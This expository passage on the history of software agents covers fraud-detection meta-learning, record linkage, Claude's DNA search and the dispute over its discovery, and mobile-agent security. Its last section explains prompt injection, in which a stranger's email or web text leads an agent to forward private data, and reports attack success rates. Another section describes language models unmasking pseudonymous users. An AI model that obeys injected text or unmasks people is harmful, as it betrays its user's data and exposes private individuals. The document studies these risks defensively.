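### Recommendations and memory today

Collaborative filtering became a standard part of online shopping and entertainment, and people stopped thinking of it as an agent. Amazon compared items instead of users, a method Shardanand and Maes had also tested. Large video services now learn mainly from what people watch and for how long, so users no longer have to give 125 ratings. This makes Lanier's problem harder to avoid, because people can watch only what they find, and the service chooses much of what they see.

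Language-model assistants learn about their users more in the way Maes's meeting agent did. An assistant with memory saves notes or past conversations as text, looks up those that seem relevant to a new request and gives them to the model with the request. Since April 2025, for example, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations as well as facts it has explicitly saved. The model normally stays the same, just as Maes's agents stored cases without turning them into general rules.

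These assistants overcome several of the old limits. The model can use any detail in the text, so nobody has to choose 32 features. A user can tell the assistant about a new timetable in one sentence, and the assistant can pursue a goal without past examples. It can also write down a procedure that worked and follow it again later, which is a simple way to learn a skill. But its use of a memory is harder to inspect than Maes's list of five cases and their distances, and it may apply an old preference where it no longer fits.

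Maes remains optimistic about agents, but in an interview for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do* she called the engineers who build them "extremely naive" about how people and computers work together. She said they optimize the systems technically and neglect the human side. She also worried that agents are still easy to trick and still fall back on biased assumptions, even though the underlying models have improved.

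## How agents combined data held in different places

Some patterns appear only in the combined records of several organizations. For example, a gang that steals card numbers may use the same trick on customers of several banks, while each bank sees only its own losses. The simplest way to combine data is to bring it all to one place, as ShopBot did with the listings its wrappers extracted and the Navy's CAST program did with its scouts' reports. Banks could not do this because competition and the law kept them from sharing customer records.

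### JAM: sending classifiers instead of records

Stolfo, Prodromidis and colleagues (1997), in *JAM*, presented a way around the problem. JAM stands for Java Agents for Meta-Learning, and the group built it at Columbia University and the Florida Institute of Technology. It works in four steps:

1. At each site, a learning agent trains a classifier on the local records. The classifier is a small program that labels a transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.
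2. The sites send each other copies of their classifiers.
3. Each site runs all the classifiers on some of its own transactions, for which it already knows the right answer.
4. A second learning program, the meta-learner, studies these predictions and works out how to combine them.

Unlike a simple vote, which treats all the classifiers as equally reliable, the meta-learner can learn that two of them are nearly always right when they agree, or that a third gives too many false alarms. In one combined classifier that Stolfo and colleagues published, the first rule labeled a transaction fraudulent if the classifiers from sites 1 and 2 both predicted fraud.

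The classifiers were also much smaller than the data. Half a million card records of 137 bytes each take up about 69 megabytes, while one of the rule sets was a few lines long.

The classifiers that Stolfo and colleagues called agents had little autonomy. The owner of each site chose the learning programs and their settings, and a classifier arrived as a finished program that did one job. This was closer to remote evaluation than to a mobile agent choosing its own route.

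In an early test, the researchers split one bank's records at random across several sites. They trained the classifiers on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, then tested them on data with 20% fraud. The best individual classifiers caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 16% of the legitimate transactions. A meta-learner gains little from classifiers that all make the same mistakes. Combining the three classifiers whose errors overlapped least still caught 80% of the frauds and reduced false alarms to 13%, while combining the four most accurate ones raised false alarms to 19%.

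### Counting fraud in dollars

The main tests used data from two banks, Chase and First Union, which each supplied 500,000 transactions from one year. Chan, Fan and colleagues, in *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, judged the classifiers by money saved, because accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. About 20% of the Chase transactions were fraudulent, so a program that approved every transaction would have been about 80% accurate while detecting no fraud.

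In their cost model, a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction, and every investigation costs a fixed overhead. If the overhead is $50, catching a $400 fraud saves $350, enough to pay for seven false alarms. Transactions smaller than the overhead are not worth investigating.

Chan and colleagues also balanced the numbers of legitimate and fraudulent transactions in the training data. They divided each month's legitimate Chase transactions into four parts and added all of that month's frauds to each part. Eight months of data gave 32 training sets. They applied four learning methods to each set and combined the resulting 128 classifiers with a meta-learner. The table shows how much money each approach would have saved on a later month's transactions.

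| Method | Saved at $50 overhead | At $75 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 classifiers combined, balanced data | $761,000 (51%) | $676,000 (46%) | $604,000 (41%) |
| One classifier, one month of balanced data (average) | $647,000 (44%) | $534,000 (36%) | $437,000 (30%) |
| 32 classifiers combined, original data | $575,000 (39%) | $519,000 (35%) | $471,000 (32%) |
| One classifier, original data (average) | $360,000 (24%) | $315,000 (21%) | $278,000 (19%) |
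| Chase's commercial system | $461,000 (31%) | $423,000 (29%) | $389,000 (26%) |

Balancing the data mattered at least as much as combining classifiers. At the two lower overheads, a single classifier trained on one month of balanced data produced larger savings than 32 combined classifiers trained on all eight months of data in its original proportions.

The comparison with Chase's system is less certain. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the commercial system had more training data and that its makers might have designed it to minimize something other than this cost. The banks' data also contained far more fraud than ordinary card traffic. When Chan and colleagues reduced fraud to 1% of transactions, their method no longer beat Chase's system, and at 0.1% neither saved any money. The researchers suggested that banks first filter out low-risk payments, such as a customer's regular phone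 bill, and use the classifiers on the rest.

### What one bank learned from the other

All the classifiers in that test were trained on Chase's own data. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated an exchange between the two banks. They divided each bank's data among six sites and trained 60 classifiers per bank. Each site then combined classifiers from its own bank's other sites, with or without the 60 from the rival bank.

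Chase recorded two fields that First Union did not, so Chase's classifiers could not work properly on First Union's data. Chan and colleagues solved this with a "bridging agent", a small model trained at Chase to estimate a missing field from the fields both banks had.

| Method | Saved at Chase | Saved at First Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chase's commercial system | $682,000 | Not available |
| Best single classifier | $762,000 | $803,000 |
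| The bank's own classifiers, combined | $818,000 | $944,000 |
| The same, without redundant classifiers | $870,000 | $943,000 |
| Both banks' classifiers, combined | $800,000 | $963,000 |
| The same, without redundant classifiers | $877,000 | $962,000 |

Adding the other bank's classifiers raised the best savings by only $7,000 at Chase, or less than 1%, and $19,000 at First Union, or 2%. Combining a bank's own classifiers had raised savings by more than $100,000 at each. First Union's gain also depended on the bridging agents. Without them, adding Chase's classifiers left First Union's savings almost unchanged at $942,000. The researchers gave no margins of error, so differences this small could be due to chance.

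The experiment showed that two organizations could use each other's models without exchanging records, but it did not rule out leaks of private information. If a rule fits only one customer, anyone who receives the rule learns something about that customer. A bridging agent reveals more, because it approximates a field that the bank may consider a trade secret. Chan and colleagues expected some banks to refuse to supply such agents.

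Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, uses the same principle on phones. Each phone trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model.

### When each site has half the pattern

Chase and First Union held similar records about different customers. Combining models is much harder when sites hold different facts about the same people or events. *Collective Mining of Bayesian Networks from Distributed Heterogeneous Data* calls this the heterogeneous case.

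Suppose a bank records whether a card payment took place at home (0) or abroad (1), and a phone company records where the cardholder's phone was at the time. A payment is fraudulent whenever the card and the phone are in different places. Both companies later find out which payments were fraudulent.

| Payment | Card, known to the bank (x) | Phone, known to the phone company (y) | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
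| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bank finds that one of the two payments at home was fraudulent, and so was one of the two abroad, so the card's location doesn't help it predict fraud. The phone company gets the same result for the phone's location. Each can only guess, and a meta-learner cannot extract a pattern from two sets of guesses. A bridging agent would not help either, because in this table the phone's location can't be predicted from the card's. More data would not help, since a million payments in the same proportions would look just as random to each company, although anyone who saw both columns would spot the rule immediately.

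Hillol Kargupta and colleagues warned in *Collective data mining from distributed, vertically partitioned feature space* that combining naive local analyses could produce an incorrect overall model. Their remedy, collective data mining, writes the unknown rule as a sum of standard terms called basis functions. For two yes-or-no fields, the sum can be

f(x, y) = w₀ + w₁a(x) + w₂a(y) + w₃a(x)a(y)

Here a(0) is 1 and a(1) is −1. The terms are orthonormal, which means that each weight can be calculated separately, as the average over all four rows of the outcome multiplied by that term. The bank can calculate w₁ alone:

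w₁ = (0×1 + 1×1 + 1×(−1) + 0×(−1)) / 4 = 0

The phone company likewise finds that w₂ is 0, and either company can find that w₀ is ½, the overall share of fraud. Only the last term needs both columns:

w₃ = (0×1 + 1×(−1) + 1×(−1) + 0×1) / 4 = −½

The complete rule is f = ½ − ½a(x)a(y), which gives 0 when the card and phone are in the same place and 1 when they are not.

According to *Distributed Data Mining* (2019), each site first estimates its own weights, and then a selected sample of each data set moves to a single site. That site uses the sample to estimate the weights of terms that combine fields from different places. Most records stay where they are, so the method reduces data sharing but does not eliminate it.

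It also requires that only a few mixed terms matter. Two yes-or-no fields have four possible terms, but 30 have more than a billion, far too many to estimate from a modest sample. The central site also needs a way to match the bank record and phone record that belong to the same payment.

### Joining records about one person

Record linkage means matching records that concern the same person or event. It can be as simple as comparing account numbers, but it often works without any shared number or name, which makes it a threat to privacy.

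Latanya Sweeney demonstrated the danger in 1997, as a graduate student at MIT. A Massachusetts agency had released hospital records of state employees after removing their names, but had left in each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details along with names. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital record.

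Simple arithmetic explains why three ordinary facts are enough. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code of 10,000 people spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 84%

In a ZIP code of 50,000 people, the share of residents with a unique combination of birth date and sex falls to about 42%. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together would probably single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006, using the 2000 census.

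However, the only match on a list may be the wrong person. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later pointed out that many adults in Cambridge were not on the voter list, and one of them could have shared Weld's details. A linking program that doesn't account for missing people will overestimate how likely its matches are to be correct.

Sweeney's method needed tables with matching columns, but a language model can compare facts scattered through ordinary writing, such as a job, a hobby and a remark about a hometown. In January 2026 Tianshi Li reported a test on interviews with scientists. Anthropic had published the interviews without names the month before. Language models with web search linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, and in some cases to one person.

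A month later, Simon Lermen and colleagues ran larger tests of matching pseudonymous accounts to their owners' profiles or other writing elsewhere. In their best result, a language-model system correctly matched 68% of accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The remaining one in ten would still be serious for the people wrongly named. The best older method found almost no matches at that level of accuracy. To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they could already establish, so one test used people who had openly linked their profiles. People who try to stay anonymous probably reveal less, so the success rate for them may be lower.

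### Claude's search of DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a far larger search for patterns, in data that was public and in one place. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argued in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs miss anything unexpected because they sort genes by features chosen in advance. A biologist can notice an oddity but doesn't have time to read billions of sequences.

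The group had Claude agents search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that this took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, without human intervention during the run. The agents found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, chose about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed these to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

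One agent found a long row of repeated DNA beside the gene for an enzyme in "jumbo phages", unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the distances between them, searched the scientific literature and sent a report to the researchers, who named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of units about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

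Biologists had already described the enzyme in 2021 in a virus called MarsHill, along with a possible associated RNA, but they had not reported the repeats or the partner gene.

Anthropic also tested how often seven of its models found the repeats. When the DNA was pasted into the request, the four most capable models found them in at least 90% of attempts. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of the attempts with files, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. As Infobae pointed out, giving the models more tools made them examine the data less closely.

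### The dispute over who found it

Days after the announcement, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen already knew about these systems. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article by Zimmer, reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. He had not published the work but had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. The newspaper reviewed his messages and files, which seemed to show that Claude had been heavily involved in the research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about the systems.

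Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a republished CNN report, he thought it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggested.

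The researchers certainly gave the agents some guidance. They chose the type of enzyme and provided five examples, and four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin. Their report did not include the exact instructions, so outsiders cannot judge how far these pointed towards jumbo phages. An agent could plausibly have noticed the repeats without knowing of Mestre's work, because in the test with seven models, capable models usually did so when they saw the sequence. But the test does not explain how the search selected that sequence from thousands. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the instructions and the full logs.

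### What the repeats might mean

A bank can use a fraud detector that predicts well without knowing why a pattern indicates fraud. Chan and colleagues tested theirs on transactions at least two months newer than the training data to see whether it still saved money. Testing on newer data also exposes coincidences, which any search across many fields will find. Thirty unrelated fields form 435 pairs, and about 22 would pass the usual 5% test for a relationship by chance alone.

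The ART repeats are too regular to dismiss as coincidence, but more DNA data cannot establish what they do. Yoon and colleagues found that during infection the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in short, separate pieces, which suggests the enzyme might use these RNAs. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, laboratory work still has to show whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs, and how the system benefits the virus.

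Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Biologists first reported CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

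## Security between agents and the computers they visit

A bank that runs a rival's fraud classifier exposes its customer records to the rival's program, and the rival risks the bank reverse-engineering that program. Mobile agents created both risks on every computer they visited. In *Securing Mobile Code*, Anderson, Beaver and colleagues (2004) called protecting a computer from the code it receives the "secure host" problem, and protecting the code from the computer the "secure mobile code" problem. Most mobile-agent systems dealt only with the secure host problem.

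### Interpreters, signatures and access lists

Nearly all these systems ran agents in an interpreter, which could block an instruction. An environment that confines a program this way is called a sandbox.

A host may want to give its own staff's agents more freedom than a stranger's, so it has to establish who owns each one. In Agent Tcl, an owner registered an agent with a secret key, using the encryption program PGP. The agent did not carry this key, since that would have exposed it to every host it visited. On each trip, the computer the agent was leaving signed it and passed on the owner's name. The next host could check which computer had sent the agent, but had to trust that computer to name the owner correctly. Gray conceded that this required a high degree of trust between servers. He also warned that an attacker could record a travelling agent and send it again, which might cause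 a host to carry out the same purchase twice.

Once a host had identified an agent's owner, it had to determine what the agent was allowed to do. Agent Tcl gave each arriving agent two interpreters. The agent ran in the untrusted one, which lacked dangerous commands, such as the one for opening a file. The trusted interpreter had a safer version of each missing command that checked an access list before doing anything.

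Each entry in an access list paired a resource with an amount. The entry (toplevel, 5), for example, allowed an agent five windows on the screen. A new agent's lists were empty except for a little running time. If the agent tried to run another program, the trusted interpreter referred the request to a "resource manager", a stationary agent that granted or refused it. The interpreter then recorded the answer. The agent could not change the lists because they were kept in the interpreter, which it did not control.

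Some misbehaviour was merely annoying, such as ringing the computer's bell or covering the screen with one window. Gray had not yet dealt with this in 1996, but he planned to give each agent a virtual screen that only the user could move or resize.

### Telescript's permits

Telescript used a permit to restrict which instructions an agent could run and to cap its lifetime, size and computation. If an agent tried a forbidden instruction, such as creating another agent, the engine blocked the instruction. If the agent exceeded a cap, the engine destroyed it.

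White explained that the agent's own authority, the place it is visiting and the region that contains the place each assign it a permit. The owner of White's shopping agent, for example, gives it a lifetime of 100 days. The agent can do only what all three permits allow, so its effective time limit is the shortest of the three and can change with every trip.

| Where the agent is | Owner's limit | Region's limit | Place's limit | Effective limit |
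|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 100 days | None | None | 100 days |
| Warehouse | 100 days | 120 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Another shop in the same region | 100 days | 120 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The engine destroys the agent on day 60 without notifying its owner, so if the price at the warehouse takes 81 days to fall far enough, the agent will no longer be running.

White's agent is designed to avoid this by reserving 10% of its permit for the trip home. It imposes a stricter, temporary permit on itself, and if it exceeds that one, the engine only notifies it. But in the code White printed, the agent calculates the reserve before it leaves home, so it is set to leave the warehouse by day 90, a month after the warehouse's limit would have destroyed it. A safer agent would read its new permit on arrival, which Telescript allowed, and leave by day 54.

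Permits also covered any new agents that an agent created. It could give them only the powers it had itself, and had to share its allowance with them. Ashley McClenaghan, in a description of the system forwarded by Johnson (1994) in *Info on Telescript*, called secure permits crucial for stopping agents from cloning themselves until a computer crashed.

### Limits on totals but not on speed

D'Agents, the later version of Agent Tcl, could limit the total processor time an agent used, but not how quickly it used it. An agent allowed 60 seconds could use the whole processor for a minute while everyone else waited. A limit of 10% of the processor at any moment would have spread the same work over ten minutes. Gray and colleagues explained that the software that ran agents' languages rarely had an efficient way to impose such limits, so most other systems had the same weakness. NOMADS was an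 exception because its custom Java interpreter could control processor, network and disk use.

Limiting the resources an agent can use on each computer doesn't protect the whole network. Gray gave the example of an agent that creates two children, each of which creates two more. After 20 rounds, the newest generation has more than a million agents, though each may use very little of its host. Gray proposed giving every agent a fixed supply of electronic currency, which it would spend on resources and divide among its children. If each agent needs at least one unit to run, 1,000 units can support no more than 1,000 agents at once. The hosts would also need to prevent anyone from spending the same unit twice.

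### Proof-carrying code

Interpreters slow programs down, partly because they check each action as it happens. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed doing all the checking before the program starts:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The program's author writes a formal proof that the program obeys the policy and sends both to the host.
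3. The host works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed without further checks.

Suppose the policy allows a program to read only the bytes of one network message, which has n bytes numbered from 0. If the program reads byte i, its author must prove that i is at least 0 and less than n. The proof is easy if the program first checks that i is in this range. If it doesn't, and i could be any number, no valid proof exists and the host rejects the program.

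The host does not have to know or trust the author. If someone changes the code in transit, the original proof will normally no longer match the code. If it still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy, although it may no longer do what its author intended.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular network messages. Each program's proof was checked once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with three established methods. If avoiding run-time checks saves one microsecond per message, a filter makes up for the time spent on a three-millisecond proof check after 3,000 messages.

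Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee wrote their filters by hand in a low-level language and used a prototype tool to generate the finished programs. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) extended the idea to mobile agents, with policies that could also cover data access and resource use. A proof guarantees only what the policy covers, so an agent with a valid proof may still give its owner a wrong answer.

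### The Xerox worms

Programs that spread from computer to computer are older than mobile agents. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where more than 100 office computers often stood idle at night. The "worm" consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. If one segment stopped responding, the others found an idle machine to run a replacement.

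To use a machine, a segment first sent a message to check that the machine was idle, then another requesting that it restart and load the worm's program over the network. The segment could not force the machine to do so. Because people sometimes left disks in their machines, Shoch and Hupp wrote the worm without the software needed to use a disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. In the morning they found dozens of crashed machines, and restarted machines soon crashed again when the worm loaded itself onto them. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on the way. Each new segment then failed as it started, so the surviving segments kept looking for replacements. Some computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a special message that made every segment quit. This stopped the worm, but 100 machines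 around the building were still down.

A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network, and someone disconnects the cable between them. Each segment treats the other as dead and starts a new segment on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, the worm occupies four machines instead of two. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop any worm exceeding set limits. After that early period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

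### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread between Internet computers through software flaws. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. He intended the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

To prevent copies from piling up, the worm checked whether a machine already had one. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He greatly underestimated how often worms would reach the same machine. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that one computer at the University of Chicago received more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all of them had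 succeeded, about 32 of the copies, or one in seven, would have been lasting. Shutting a computer down removed the worm, but people typically did that only every week or two.

In Spafford's account, by contrast, one worm in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. The rest did check, but a worm due to quit first finished much of its other work. The check could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, so overloading led to more overloading.

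The worm reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers on the Internet and made many of them unusable. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. By then, programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere had published their own fixes.

Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. A court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that it was enough that he had intentionally accessed computers without authorization.

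A shared allowance like Telescript's could have contained the Xerox worm, because the worm's copies would eventually have used up the allowance. It would not have stopped the Morris worm, which got in through flaws in ordinary network programs and so ran outside any sandbox.

Agents could also help defend a network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Intelligent agents challenge computer intruders* describes a group of agents that shared information about unusual requests and could cut off a computer that an attacker had taken over. The agents protected five linked computers from a team of four expert hackers for two working days. The lead scientist said that such agents on every Internet computer would have stopped the I-Love-You virus at the first machine, but a test on five computers is weak evidence for that.

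### What a host can do to an agent

A host has to read an agent's instructions to run them, so it can also copy the agent, change it, or run it repeatedly with different data. A host that does such things is called a malicious host. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, wrote that agents have "no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret" because such a host can see their complete internal state.

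A shopping agent like White's carries a $90 price limit. A dishonest warehouse can read that limit and quote $90, even if its own price has fallen to $85.74. It can also delete any lower quotes the agent has collected from other shops. The Telescript language gave a place no way to hold an agent captive, but McClenaghan noted that someone who modified the interpreter could do it.

Researchers disagreed about how much the risk of tampering mattered. Dag Johansen told Milojicic that protecting agents from it was the hardest security problem. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle reached a similar conclusion in a survey of agents that make secure transactions. David Kotz agreed that it was the biggest security problem but said that many applications could avoid it. The Navy's scouts, for instance, visited only a computer on their own side, but agents that visit competing shops on an open network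 can't avoid the problem.

### Detecting tampering afterwards

Gray accepted that a host has full control over any agent running on it, so the practical aim was to detect the damage when the agent next reached a trustworthy computer.

Yee proposed a way to protect results that an agent had already collected, such as price quotes from several shops. The agent starts with a secret key and uses it to calculate a short code from the first shop's quote. Before leaving, it replaces the key with a new one, derived from the old key by a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The third shop can find the third key and calculate later ones, but it cannot recover the first two, so it cannot alter the first two quotes without the agent's owner noticing. This protection depends on the first two shops deleting their keys, and it does not cover quotes collected after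 the agent has visited a dishonest host.

Giovanni Vigna's execution traces, from the late 1990s, let an owner check an agent's whole run. Each host logs the steps the agent took and the data it received from outside. The host then signs a fingerprint of the log, which commits the host to that version, and sends the fingerprint on. If the owner later becomes suspicious, the host must produce the full log, and the owner reruns the agent with the recorded data and compares the results. Suppose the log shows that the agent read prices of $95 and $110, but the agent returned with $110 as the lower price. The rerun gives $95, and the signed fingerprint shows which host was responsible.

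Logs can become very long, and the owner has to suspect something before requesting them. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) describes a more general check, which compares the agent's state with the state an honest host would have produced. None of these methods can detect a host that runs the agent correctly but gives it false data. If the warehouse enters a price of $90 instead of $85.74, the rerun uses $90 too. The owner also cannot take back a secret the host has already read.

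### Computing with encrypted functions

Sander and Tschudin (1998), in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, showed that for some calculations, software alone could hide a program from the computer running it. Most people in the field had believed that this required special hardware.

Their method uses encryption that lets anyone calculate E(a + b) from E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of a and b. Anyone can also calculate E(ax) from E(a) and an unencrypted number x. Numbers hidden as exponents behave this way, since gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ and (gᵃ)ˣ = gᵃˣ. A practical scheme also needs a secret key that lets only the owner decrypt.

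Suppose the owner's secret formula is f(x) = 3x² + 5x + 2, and the host has the value x = 4. The owner encrypts the coefficients and sends E(3), E(5) and E(2). The host multiplies the first by 16 and the second by 4, then adds everything up:

E(3 × 16 + 5 × 4 + 2) = E(70)

The agent carries E(70) home, where the owner decrypts it. The host has done all the work without learning the coefficients or the answer.

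A shopping agent usually has to act on its answer, but encrypted functions hide that answer from the host. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out that they work only if the code's owner alone learns the result. If the host learned it too, it could run the agent repeatedly to discover its secrets. For example, if the agent accepts any price up to a secret whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024, a host that sees each decision can find the limit in ten tries by halving the range each time. The paper's solution is an independent third party that takes part in the calculation and needs only minimal trust.

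Signing an order is a related difficulty, because an agent that carries its owner's secret key lets the host sign anything. Sander and Tschudin suggested merging the key with the terms of the purchase. In 2000, Panayiotis Kotzanikolaou and colleagues published a version based on RSA, a common signature method. The owner turns the terms, such as "one flight to Boston, at most $400", into a number h and uses the secret key d to calculate k = hᵈ. The agent carries h and k but not d. A host whose offer corresponds to the number x calculates kˣ, and anyone can check it with the public key e:

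(kˣ)ᵉ = hˣ

Each of these calculations keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number. The signature is tied to h, so the host cannot use it for a $900 flight. But the host can still read the terms and charge the full $400.

### Scrambled code and the 2001 proof

Fritz Hohl, at the University of Stuttgart, suggested in 1998 that an agent needs to keep its secrets only for a limited time. Its owner would scramble the code so that working out how it functioned took longer than the visit. Everything valuable the agent carried, such as electronic money, would have an expiry date. Hohl called this a time-limited black box. However, nobody could prove the minimum time a given scrambling would hold against an attacker with better tools.

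In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that perfect scrambling is impossible as a general method. They wanted an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs so that having the code reveals no more than seeing the answers it gives. Their counterexample uses two programs:

- Program C contains two long secret numbers, α and β. It outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input. It outputs 1 if that program turns α into β, and 0 otherwise.

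Someone who can only send inputs to C and see its outputs will almost certainly never guess α, so C looks just like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D. D then outputs 1, which shows that C is a different program. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

A time limit does not help with such a program, because running D takes very little time. However, the proof does not rule out hiding particular useful programs or meeting a weaker standard. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve one such standard, called indistinguishability obfuscation, under widely accepted assumptions. Their construction is still far too slow for practical use.

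### Encrypted computing and secure hardware since then

Sander and Tschudin's method worked for formulas such as polynomials. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data. It can also hide the agent's program by treating the program as encrypted input to a general-purpose calculation.

The main drawback of homomorphic encryption is that it is slow. In 2017 one of the fastest systems took about 13 milliseconds for each logic gate, the smallest step of a calculation. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 160 gates, so it would have taken roughly two seconds, while an ordinary processor needs less than a billionth of a second. Newer systems are much faster but still impractical for most large programs. They work for small tasks. Since 2024 Apple has used homomorphic encryption to let iPhones look up information about callers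 without revealing the number to the server. The results stay encrypted, so a host cannot act on them, and the owner needs a separate proof that the host did the right calculation.

Secure hardware is far faster. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* proposed giving each host trusted hardware to run agents, with a protocol that let owners rely on it. Current processors from Intel and AMD offer something similar. They keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the computer's administrator cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which the owner checks before sending any secrets. The slowdown is often less than 10%.

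The agent's owner now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. In October 2025 researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needed physical access to the computer. Both manufacturers say they don't protect against such attacks, but the owner of a malicious host has that access.

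### Prompt injection

Most language-model agents run on their user's computer or in an AI company's data center rather than moving to the sites they visit, so a hostile website cannot access their code, but it can supply text for them to read. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no completely reliable way to keep them apart. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. For example, an agent asked to summarize the day's email might follow instructions in a stranger's message to forward private documents.

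The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. The following year, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the hostile text could reach a model through web pages and other material it retrieved. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the user clicking anything.

Prompt injection resembles an attack by a malicious host in one important way, because the agent takes its owner's secrets and authority into material that a stranger controls. But a malicious host has complete power over the agent, while a prompt injection works only some of the time, and the attacker sees nothing unless the agent sends it. The owner also controls the computer the agent runs on and can limit what the agent does from outside the model. However, a prompt injection is much easier to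 attempt, since the attacker doesn't have to run a host and can post a review on an honest shop's website instead.

Attack success rates have varied widely between tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its experimental browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, on a different test with an attacker that adapted its methods. In a public competition that the security company Gray Swan reported on in 2026, 8,648 of 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

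An attacker can usually try more than once. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded by then, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks worked. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests.

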